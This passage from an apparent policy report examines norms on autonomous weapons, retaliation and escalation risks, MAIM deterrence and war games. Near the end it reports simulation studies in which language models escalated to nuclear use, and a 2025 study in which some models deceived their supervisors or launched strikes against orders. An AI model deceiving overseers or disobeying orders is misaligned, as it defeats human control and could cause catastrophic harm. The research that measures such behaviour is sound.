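Price's 2019 article proposes judging a norm's strength by what kind of violations occur, how third parties react, whether belief matches practice, and whether states carry out the rule and build institutions for it.

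| Evidence | Sign of a strong norm | Sign of a weak or fading one |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Other governments leave gas alone | More of them use it or prepare to |
| Excuses | The accused deny the act | The accused admit it and defend it |
| Treatment of allies | Governments condemn friends and enemies alike | They find reasons to excuse friends |
| Victims | Attacks on unpopular groups draw the same response | Only some deaths cause an outcry |
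| Borderline chemicals | States settle the doubtful cases | Armies adopt the chemicals without debate |

The evidence on excuses favours Price. Russell's *Navigating the chemical weapons taboo* analysed Russian foreign ministry statements about the Syrian investigations between 2013 and 2022 and concluded that the taboo had influenced Russia's response. The OPCW's powers also grew to include assigning blame in Syria.

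The evidence on whether states copy violations is mixed. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes the chemical weapons ban as "eroding fast" and names Russia and North Korea as violators along with Syria. But some of the best-known cases are poisonings of individuals, such as the 2017 killing of the North Korean leader's half-brother with the nerve agent VX, and these are weak evidence of what armies would do in battle. SIPRI's *Strengthening Global Regimes* (2020) warns only that the prohibition may erode if the major powers remain divided.

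The norm against chemical weapons looks weakest where the response depends on who the violator's allies and victims are. Russia used its veto to protect Syria, and reports of chemical attacks in Darfur drew almost no reaction. Condemnation alone also had little effect on Syria. The Arms Control Association's *Collateral Damage* observes that the attacks continued even though governments stayed united in condemning them.

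The norm against chemical weapons seems to have survived and gained some institutions, but it seems to have done little to restrain a government with a powerful protector. Nobody can show that the norm is stronger than it would have been if Syria had never used gas.

### Norms that armies make in practice

Price and his critics mostly discuss what governments said and did in public. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that armies also create norms by developing, testing and using weapons, usually with little public discussion. Scholars had concentrated on fundamental norms about what is right, such as respect for human rights. Bode and Huelss add procedural norms about what works in an organisation, such as reacting quickly or keeping one's own soldiers alive. An army may adopt a practice because it is efficient and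 later come to see it as the proper way to fight.

Bode and Huelss's main example is the American use of piloted drones to kill suspected terrorists. The strikes were legally contested but became routine, and in a 2013 poll 75 per cent of American voters approved of them. Bode and Huelss argue that the strikes set a precedent that other states can now exploit and that would be difficult to reverse. They do not claim that the strikes created new customary law. Too few states had followed the practice, and custom also requires a belief that the law allows or demands it.

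Human control could weaken in the same way. Suppose an army tells its pilots to study every target for a minute. Enemy jamming makes a minute too long, so commanders reduce it to ten seconds. A year later, one operator is watching six drones and can only veto their choices. New recruits learn only this routine, and an ally buys the system along with its training manual. Nobody has proposed giving up human control, and officials can truthfully say that a person supervises every attack. If diplomats later have to define "context-appropriate" control, the army can cite years of normal practice.

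Other governments cannot object to an army's prohibited use of AI while it is secret. If they say nothing after somebody exposes it, the army can present their silence as consent.

In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) looks for this process in three kinds of system, the oldest of which is air defence. From the 1960s, armed forces increasingly automated air defence because people were too slow to stop low-flying anti-ship missiles. Operators became supervisors with little to do until they had to decide, often within seconds. Bode considers this a factor in the downing of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and in two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By one estimate, 89 states operate air defence systems of various types, but the estimate does not show how many use them in a fully automatic mode.

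Loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target, are in service with at least 15 armed forces. The anti-personnel models that Bode examined can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A drone with a 50-kilometre range could in principle strike anywhere within about 7,850 square kilometres, and the person who launches it may not know where. Most manufacturers say that a person stays in control, but many also hint that their drones could attack without one.

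STM, the maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". After the UN panel's report on Libya, the company described missions that an operator fully performs, "in line with the Man-in-the-Loop principle". STM evidently thought that autonomy had become embarrassing, which is a sign of a norm by Finnemore and Sikkink's test. But rewording the marketing does not remove any of the drone's capabilities.

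Bode argues that decision-support systems also weaken human control, because people have to decide quickly and tend to trust computers. The evidence for this is more limited. It comes mostly from reports on American, Ukrainian and Israeli systems, and the cases journalists uncover may not be typical.

Bode concludes that states now treat a reduced form of human control as appropriate, although they never set out to. The cases show that engineers and commanders have given operators less to do and less time to do it, but they are weaker evidence that anybody thinks this is right. An army might own a system with an automatic mode and regard that mode as a last resort. Finnemore and Sikkink wanted to measure norms separately from behaviour, because a norm inferred from what armies do cannot explain why they do it. Better evidence would be a training manual that presents ten-second approvals as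 good practice, or a commander who reprimands an operator for taking longer.

Some military habits also work against autonomy. Bode and Huelss note that armed forces are organised around control, and that the United States cancelled several autonomous programmes after spending heavily on them. They also cite an analyst who found a "cultural disinclination" in US forces to leave attack decisions to software.

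Meanwhile, public commitments have multiplied. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, count at least seven international initiatives on governing military AI. Public commitments to human control can therefore become firmer even as that control weakens. Sweijs and Romansky write that some states engage in "norm signalling", professing a norm for the sake of their reputation without changing what they do.

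### Two paths after an exposed attack

Once investigators expose an autonomous attack, the response could strengthen or weaken the norm against such attacks. Governments might agree on what happened, condemn it, impose some penalty and write a clearer rule. Or the accused government might deny the charge, its rivals might copy the weapon, and within a few years such attacks might no longer make the news. Both could begin at the same time, because a government can condemn a weapon while developing one itself.

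A clear line makes condemnation easier. If a treaty banned every autonomous weapon that targets people, as the Red Cross proposes, observers would only need to establish what kind of weapon was used and what it was built to attack. Under a rule requiring "context-appropriate" control, they would also have to argue about the context, which the accused could usually dispute. But the clearer rule might attract fewer of the states that matter. Sweijs and Romansky argue that a norm spreads more easily when states are willing to adopt it, outsiders can check compliance, and somebody can enforce it. A vague rule is easier for states to accept but harder to check and enforce.

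Governments are also more likely to condemn an attack together if they can examine the same evidence. The yellow rain accusation persuaded few countries. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, Ukrainian officials controlled the wreckage, so a government that wanted to stay out of the argument could say it had not seen proof.

What the accused government says then matters in the way Kratochwil and Ruggie described:

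| The government's reply | What it implies about a rule requiring human control |
|---|---|
| A pilot chose the target | It accepts the rule and disputes the facts |
| Jamming cut the link and the software took over | It accepts the rule and asks for an exception |
| The enemy did it first | It will keep the rule only if the enemy does |
| No law requires a person to choose | It rejects the rule |
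| No comment | It leaves others to decide what the silence means |

Price treats denials as support for the norm, which is reasonable for gas. Laboratories can find sarin in soil and blood, so a government that denies using it risks looking foolish. A government whose drone has a control link can deny that an attack was autonomous with much less fear of contrary evidence, so its denial is much weaker evidence of how seriously it takes the rule. An army could carry out autonomous attacks for ten years while denying each of them.

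An early test of a norm against autonomous weapons would be how governments treat their friends. Russia and Ukraine have both worked on weapons that select their own targets. If a Western government condemned the Russian weapons while paying for the Ukrainian ones, Moscow would call the norm a pretext. The government could reasonably reply that the Russian drone killed civilians, whereas the Ukrainian manufacturer reported that its weapons killed only soldiers. But that is an argument for the existing law protecting civilians. A government that wants a norm against autonomy itself would have to criticise the Ukrainian weapons as well.

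A weapon's military usefulness encourages other countries to adopt it. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), a reporter who had spent time with Ukrainian drone units writes that drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties. Autonomy keeps drones working through jamming, so it is very valuable to both the Ukrainian and Russian armies. Bode and Huelss expected that once one country introduced autonomous weapons, their perceived advantages would press others to follow.

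The article quotes Illia, a Ukrainian soldier, who says that if the enemy breaks the norms of warfare, "we must respond accordingly". He was speaking about Russian violations in general, and he also described automatic guidance locking on to vehicles whether or not they were civilian. Other soldiers wanted limits. Vasyl, who commands a drone unit, would use AI only to guide munitions to coordinates chosen beforehand, and Danilo thought that a person must take part in every process. Soldiers fighting the same enemy therefore disagree, though a few interviews cannot show what most of them believe.

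Military usefulness does not always decide whether a norm holds. Finnemore and Sikkink recount how the Red Cross had to persuade commanders that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning wars. Campaigners against autonomous weapons would have to make a similar argument, perhaps that weapons that choose their own targets are too unpredictable for commanders to rely on. That argument will be harder to make if the weapons improve.

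### Votes and statements in 2025 and 2026

If exposure had moved governments towards a ban, some of the effect should appear in their votes. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. In October 2026, three months after the Zaporizhzhia strike, a resolution in a UN committee received 163 votes to 5, with nine abstentions. Support rose from 90 to 92 per cent of the recorded votes, but the texts and the voting bodies differed, so a change that small is not evidence of a shift towards a ban.

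The largest change was toward opposition. According to AI Frontiers, the United States voted for the 2024 resolution but voted against in 2026. The new American administration that took office in January 2025 preferred voluntary norms, which is a likelier explanation for the change than any use of drones. Israel, which was not among the three opponents in 2024, also voted no in 2026.

Support for negotiating from the Geneva draft grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. That year included the Zaporizhzhia deaths and the *New York Times* investigation of them. It was also the last year of the expert group's mandate, when campaigners were pressing governments to take a position and the text was nearly finished. Any of these could explain the increase. The content of the draft moved less clearly in the campaigners' favour. Ten days after the investigation appeared,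 the chair removed the paragraph on making and acquiring unlawful autonomous weapons. The dispute over the paragraph's wording explains the removal, but the news evidently wasn't enough to prevent it.

There is also no clear baseline for comparison. The UN panel had written about the Kargu-2 in 2021, and Ukrainian specialists were warning about autonomous Russian drones by the spring of 2025, so governments alarmed by such weapons had several years to say so.

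A government citing the attack as its reason for changing position would be a stronger sign of influence. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, cited the reported deaths and joined calls for an urgent ban. But he does not speak for a state, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and urged states to ban them.

Russia's conduct fits neither path neatly. Its diplomats did not immediately respond to the reports of the deaths, and in Geneva that September they argued against new restrictions. That is close to rejecting the rule, but Russia had already voted against the 2024 resolution, so its opposition to new rules predates the reports.

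The evidence of imitation is also weak. Jamming gave Ukraine and Russia the same reason to want weapons that select their own targets, so Ukraine's tests of such weapons were not necessarily a reply to Russia's autonomous drones. The Ukrainian manufacturer dates its lethal test to about 2024, the year before Ukraine published its analysis of the Russian V2U drone.

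## How could retaliation for prohibited AI use escalate?

Retaliation is any act that penalizes a state for something it did. Governments can respond to a violation with condemnation, sanctions or force, and a government that uses force over a banned weapon may end up in a larger war than it wanted. No state has yet retaliated for a breach of a ban on autonomous weapons, because no such ban exists. To see how retaliation could escalate, suppose that two hostile states have joined a treaty requiring a person to choose every target.

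### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds exist only in people's minds, so one side can cross the other's without noticing. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at an air-defence target simply because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles in that conflict as a major escalation.

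Escalation is deliberate when a state knows it is crossing a line and expects to gain by it, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. It is inadvertent when a state means to act but does not foresee how the other side will take it. In 1950, American-led UN forces advanced into North Korea after dismissing the possibility that China would intervene. China did intervene, and the war went on for more than two years. In *AI and International Security*, a 2023 report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas also distinguishes accidental escalation, which may begin when someone misuses a weapon.

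Threats deter only deliberate escalation. A state that doesn't realise it is crossing a line won't weigh the penalty, so the RAND study concludes that others must first make it aware of the line. The heavy punishment Iklé favoured could not prevent an accidental breach and might make its consequences worse.

### From an accusation to a wider war

A false alarm could widen a war. Suppose a treaty bans drones that choose their own targets. One army's drones steer themselves, but its pilots choose every target. The enemy mistakes these drones for banned ones and responds by letting its own drones choose targets. The first army knows it kept the treaty, so its commanders see an unprovoked violation and retaliate, and each government believes the other cheated first.

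Fujimoto and Benz recount one of the most dangerous false alarms of the Cold War. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite and computer system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was supposed to report it to his superiors as an attack, but he doubted his equipment and declared the warning a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles.

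Investigators may also blame a real attack on the wrong state. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns. Framing a country for an attack with cheap drones would not require advanced AI. A third party that wanted two rivals to fight could buy the same airframe and computer module that one of them uses and load software copied from a captured drone.

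Armies misidentify drones even when nobody is trying to frame anyone. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) describes preliminary reports that the defenders of Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, may have mistaken the drone that killed three American soldiers there for one of their own returning.

The weapon may also malfunction. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) imagine an autonomous weapon on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. This would breach the imagined treaty even though nobody ordered it. The weapon's owner could truthfully blame a malfunction, but a government that had ordered the attack would probably say the same. Fujimoto and Benz point out that governments usually settle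 such misunderstandings by exchanging evidence until they agree on an explanation. But AI failures are often hard to explain, and a government that doesn't know why its weapon fired cannot convincingly promise that it won't fire again.

Retaliation in kind could end the ban by leaving neither side following it, even if the response seems proportionate and doesn't make the war much worse. An 1899 declaration had prohibited shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Germany's first large chlorine attack, in April 1915, released the gas from cylinders instead, and Britain replied with gas that September. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, neither side regarded the Allied gas attacks as a significant further escalation.

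An army that responded to an enemy's prohibited use of autonomous drones by doing the same could later return its drones to human control by changing a setting, but the enemy could not easily see the change. Pakistan warned the Geneva group in 2023 that in a crisis, autonomous weapons could lead to "a spiral of reprisals".

A victim may prefer to attack the network that controls the drones. In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen studied how attacks like this might turn a conventional war in Europe nuclear. If NATO destroyed Soviet air-defence radars and attacked Soviet missile submarines as part of ordinary operations, Soviet leaders might fear the imminent loss of both their early warning and their ability to strike back. They might then use nuclear weapons while they still could.

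Retaliation could also escalate if a drone unit's communications shared a network with nuclear forces. A state that bombed the network to stop illegal drone attacks could appear to be preparing a nuclear first strike. American strategy already aims to integrate nuclear communications with the wider command network.

Data centres would be poor targets for this kind of retaliation. A drone's recognition software needs so little computing power that destroying a data centre would punish the violator without disarming it. If hospitals and banks used the same servers, the attack would also harm civilians, and the violator might feel obliged to retaliate.

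Escalation could also begin without any new decision to use force. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes governments that tighten their defence policies to look tough in negotiations and program their drone fleets to follow them. The fleets' automatic responses then trigger one another. The scenario ends with the death of almost everyone, which is far from where it starts, but its first few steps are plausible. Suppose one army's system shoots down any drone that crosses the border. The enemy's system destroys any battery that shoots down its drones, and the first army's system then attacks whatever destroyed the battery. A drone blown off course could set off all three responses within minutes. Commanders would have approved each rule as a defensive measure without anyone approving the sequence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes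 the related point that escalation need not begin with an AI deciding on its own to start a conflict.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this danger with the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading helped drive US share prices down within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's software halted trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Two armies have no comparable mechanism to halt them both unless they agree on one beforehand.

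### How often would an alarm be right?

Several of these routes begin with a government acting on weak evidence. A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak the evidence from even a good test can be.

Suppose armies carry out 10,000 drone attacks, of which 100 break the rule. A test catches 95 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other attacks. It therefore flags 95 violations, along with 495 of the 9,900 attacks that kept the rule, so only 16 per cent of its 590 alarms are correct. If a minister heard that the test was "95 per cent accurate" and retaliated after an alarm, there would be about a five in six chance that the minister was retaliating against an attack that had kept the rule.

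Investigators could apply a second test, with the same error rates, to the 590 flagged attacks. If its errors were independent of the first test's, it would again flag about 90 of the 95 real violations, but about 25 of the 495 false alarms. About 78 per cent of the attacks flagged twice would be real violations.

It is hard to find two tests whose errors are independent. For example, the first test might check whether the drone transmitted a radio signal, and the second whether its wreck has an antenna. A drone that a pilot steers through a glass fibre could cause a false alarm on both tests if investigators never found the spool. If such drones caused a fifth of the first test's false alarms, the second test would repeat those 99 mistakes and add about 20 others.

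| | Violations flagged | Permitted attacks flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Two independent tests | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Two tests fooled by the same drones | 90 | 119 | 43% |

Two intelligence agencies that rely on the same informant have the same problem. Their agreement may reassure a government more than it should.

The result also depends on how common violations are. If half of the 10,000 attacks broke the rule, 95 per cent of the first test's alarms would be correct. An alarm is therefore much stronger evidence against an army that cheats often than against one that rarely does. But the accuser must estimate how often the enemy cheats to interpret an alarm, and a government at war may overestimate.

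How certain a government should be before retaliating depends on how harmful it would be to punish an innocent state compared with letting a violation pass. If 16 per cent of alarms are correct, retaliation makes sense only if letting a violation pass is more than five times as harmful as punishing an innocent state. If 78 per cent are correct, retaliation makes sense unless wrongful punishment is more than about three and a half times as harmful as letting a violation pass. Wrongly punishing a nuclear power could easily be that harmful, so even positive results from two good tests might not justify a military response.

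However, the second test is slower, because finding and examining a wreck may take days or weeks, whereas a radio receiver can give a result within minutes. During that time, a violator can keep attacking, and the victim's public may demand a response. Requiring both tests also raises the number of missed violations from five to about ten.

Defenders can make the most urgent decisions without establishing whether an attacker used prohibited AI. For example, they can shoot down an approaching drone without knowing whether a person chose its target. They need to know that only to accuse or punish the drone's owner, which can often wait. Waiting is harder for an army that is losing ground to what it believes are autonomous drones and wants to use its own immediately.

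### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Supporters of one much-discussed proposal accept the risk of acting on incomplete evidence because they think waiting could be fatal. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of Scale AI) described what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly every domain, could dominate all other states, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin by secretly disrupting the training of a model, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. States that expected this response would hold back from trying to dominate.

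The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, states would act first, against a capability they feared, without having to prove a treaty violation. No treaty prohibits building superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", but they accept that few people yet agree and expect norms to change. For now, a state that bombed a rival's data centre would have to explain why this did not violate the UN Charter's binding restrictions on the use of force.

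The proposal depends on states being able to see how far their rivals have got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Spies and satellites can track chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no visible sign. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. Arnold also imagines a false alarm, in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud-computing service and the United States mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence. A government that suspects a breakthrough must choose between waiting for better evidence and attacking. If each side expects the other to attack on suspicion, both have a reason to strike first.

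Other critics focus on when an attack would be justified. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI advances in small steps, none of which may seem worth a war. Hendrycks has suggested setting the threshold at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this threshold comes so late that rivals would have very little time to notice and respond. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also sees no obvious threshold and quotes his earlier warning, made with two colleagues, of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

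Sabotage might also lead to escalation if it doesn't work well enough. MIRI expects sabotage only to delay a project, since developers can restart training from a saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, a successful cyberweapon against Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If delay is not enough to deter a rival, the saboteur may have to threaten targets unrelated to AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers learned to block covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, a dangerously unstable situation. Wildeford and Delaney think even a cyberattack might risk a nuclear response, based on their reading of American nuclear policy from 2018.

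Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race for superintelligence itself, because states would spy on rival projects and consider attacking them even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They think talks about thresholds, inspections and an understood sequence of increasingly severe steps would make those attacks less likely to escalate. This is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with a world in which nobody feels threatened, but a weaker one to those who think announcing a doctrine of sabotage would encourage states to prepare for it.

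The two maintain that automated AI research is a usable threshold because, in most projections, months or years separate that point from superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could draw a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. This is weak evidence for deterrence, since rivals may not have wanted to take the grid down.

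Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) say it doesn't require anyone to know who carried out the sabotage, because developers will fear it either way. That may be enough to make developers cautious, but a government whose data centre has just been destroyed will want to know who did it. If it retaliates against the wrong country, the sabotage will have started a new conflict.

Much of the remaining dispute is about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance would give one country complete dominance. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their societies harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.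 Hendrycks and Khoja would discourage some forms of protection, because a rival could see a heavily defended project as a bid for dominance. Promises of restraint would be hardest to keep if progress were sudden, which is also when they would matter most. Mazarr acknowledges that leaders who expected a rapid shift in power might be tempted to attack.

A breach of a treaty on autonomous weapons would usually put governments under less time pressure, because the attack would already have happened and spending another month on the evidence would be unlikely to give the violator permanent dominance. Governments that treated every suspected breach as an approaching catastrophe would take on the risks of MAIM without facing the threat that mainly justifies it.

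### The risk of not responding

Restraint can also let violations continue. Iraq and Syria kept using gas when other governments did little to stop them. If governments waited for near certainty before acting, an army that was good at destroying evidence could break the ban indefinitely.

Governments have options between bombing and doing nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that early, limited steps can show a rival that it is approaching a line and that worse may follow. Their argument is about superintelligence, but it applies at least as well to a treaty that bans installing autonomous targeting software. If monitors suspected a breach months before an offensive, other governments could ask questions, demand an inspection and publish what they knew. An alarm with a 16 per cent chance of being correct would justify questioning a country, but not bombing it.

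The historical record also gives some reassurance. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare because leaders often hold back even after an opponent has crossed a line they had drawn. The three deaths at Tower 22 did not start a war between the United States and Iran, and Iran's large drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 did not start a full-scale war. The United States and Israel did, however, deliberately go to war with Iran in February 2026. Puscas likewise notes that when tensions are very high, people have more often than not looked for a way out.

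That record comes from crises in which people decided whether to retaliate and usually had time to think. Automated forces might not give them that time. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane. American officials had agreed a few days earlier to bomb the missile site responsible if this happened. President Kennedy decided to wait, but a system programmed to carry out the agreed response would have attacked.

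## What do war games and simulations show about escalation?

No government has yet had to respond to a breach of a ban on autonomous weapons, so researchers study invented crises. In a war game, people play officials or commanders and decide what their side will do. RAND ran one with AI and autonomous systems for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems.

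If a treaty required a person to choose every target, an army that switched its drones to autonomous mode as a warning would be threatening to break the treaty. It would already be in breach if the treaty also banned installing the software. The enemy might also miss the warning, since it usually cannot see which mode a drone is in.

Wong and colleagues infer that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. Both ideas are plausible, but a single war game can show only that fast machines might cause unintended escalation, not how often they would.

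### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Repeating a game with one detail changed gives better evidence about causes. Lin-Greenberg (2022) did this in *Wargame of Drones*, dividing 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and an MC-12, whose four crew members died, for the other three.

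None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. They proposed measures such as condemning Katunia at the UN, threatening sanctions and sending fighters to escort later flights. All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended strikes, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the crew's bodies.

Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they had lost, the probability that random assignment would give all three the crewed aircraft is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent.

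The discussions suggest that the drone teams held back because they thought they had lost little and worried that a strike would start a larger conflict. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team concluded. Players joked about the missing drone, whereas an officer whose team had lost a crew said "the gloves are off". Anger mattered to some extent, as Lin-Greenberg had expected, but the teams talked mostly about preventing further attacks. The drone teams worried more than he had expected about appearing weak, and they looked for ways to respond without killing anyone.

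The teams that lost the MC-12 talked about the crew and never mentioned money, although price might have explained some of the difference in responses. The MC-12 cost about $17 million and the Predator about $4 million. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar incident. They favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft had been rescued, so deaths cannot be the whole explanation.

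Lin-Greenberg infers that drones can help keep real crises under control. Two incidents from 2015 fit this. Russia publicly ignored Türkiye's downing of a Russian drone that October, but after Türkiye shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. He adds that restraint might not last if a state kept losing drones, particularly if it had few. His players were military planners, whereas elected leaders might care more about public opinion.

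But if shooting down a drone rarely brings retaliation, rivals may do it more often. Lin-Greenberg found support for this in another war game. *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026), a report of a talk in Boston, calls this pattern the moral hazard effect and contrasts it with the "escalation control" effect.

The games are easy to misapply to a ban on autonomous weapons because their drones were remotely piloted and were the targets of the attack. In the cases a ban would cover, the drone is usually the attacker. A government that lost three soldiers to an autonomous drone would be in much the same position as the teams that lost a crew, and it might not care that the attacking side had risked nobody.

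Uncrewed weapons could also affect whether a war starts. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, includes a mathematical model in which autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the chances of success, lowering the economic costs and increasing the political benefits of fighting. But it also found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russians' support for a hypothetical intervention, while moral arguments had the largest effect.

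### Language models in 2024 and 2025

Governments are also bringing large language models, the software behind chatbots, into defence work, where the models' advice may reach the people who decide on retaliation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in charge of invented countries, while another model described the consequences of their decisions. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, all five showed some initial escalation, which was sometimes sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare.

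Earlier simulations without human players could not show whether people would have done better than the models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same crisis. Players first set rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. The teams then planned for China's reaction.

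The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the later models matched the experts less closely. GPT-3.5 was the most confrontational of the three. It became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

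The results of this study are mixed, although other researchers often cite it as showing that language models are more aggressive than experts. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon help with targeting. Lamparth and colleagues scored aggressiveness by subtracting the number of calming actions from the number of aggressive ones. The models scored lower than the humans when they decided without first writing out a discussion among the players. Adding that discussion raised their scores and brought them closer to the human ones.

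The language models' simulated discussions were unnaturally harmonious, and describing every player as a pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change the decisions. The results support Lamparth and colleagues' conclusion that officials should be cautious about substituting such models for human advisers.

The human experts' choices depended on whether China seemed to want escalation. The AI weapon's accuracy and its crew's training had no measurable effect, but with only 48 teams, the study could have missed a moderate one. The players represented the country whose weapon had misfired, so the game shows how an accused government might behave, not how its accuser would.

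A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues tested whether 12 models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen2.5, would take catastrophic actions by themselves. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey of research on language models, reports that the study ran 14,400 simulations. Some models deceived their supervisors or launched nuclear strikes against orders, and stronger reasoning often made such behaviour more likely. Even rare behaviour will appear in so many runs, so the results are better evidence that models can disobey than that they usually do. They still show that an instruction not to attack is an unreliable safeguard.

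### Three simulations from 2026

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced their intentions, then secretly chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how far each model escalated.

| Highest level reached, as a share of the model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
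|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts and posturing, or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons, or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes, or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The second row may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Threatening strategic strikes ranks higher on the escalation ladder than using tactical nuclear weapons, so a model that only made the threat would apparently still count in that row.

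GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne infers that time pressure changed its behaviour, but the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may have led the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they avoided concessions to protect their reputations. The design of the game may also have contributed, since every game had a winner and no real cities were at risk.

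Payne also built in accidents, which resemble malfunctions in an autonomous weapon. The game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one and told only that model that it was an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began with such an accident, although the model had already chosen very dangerous actions. Both accidents ended the game, so neither showed whether the opponent would accept that the escalation was accidental.

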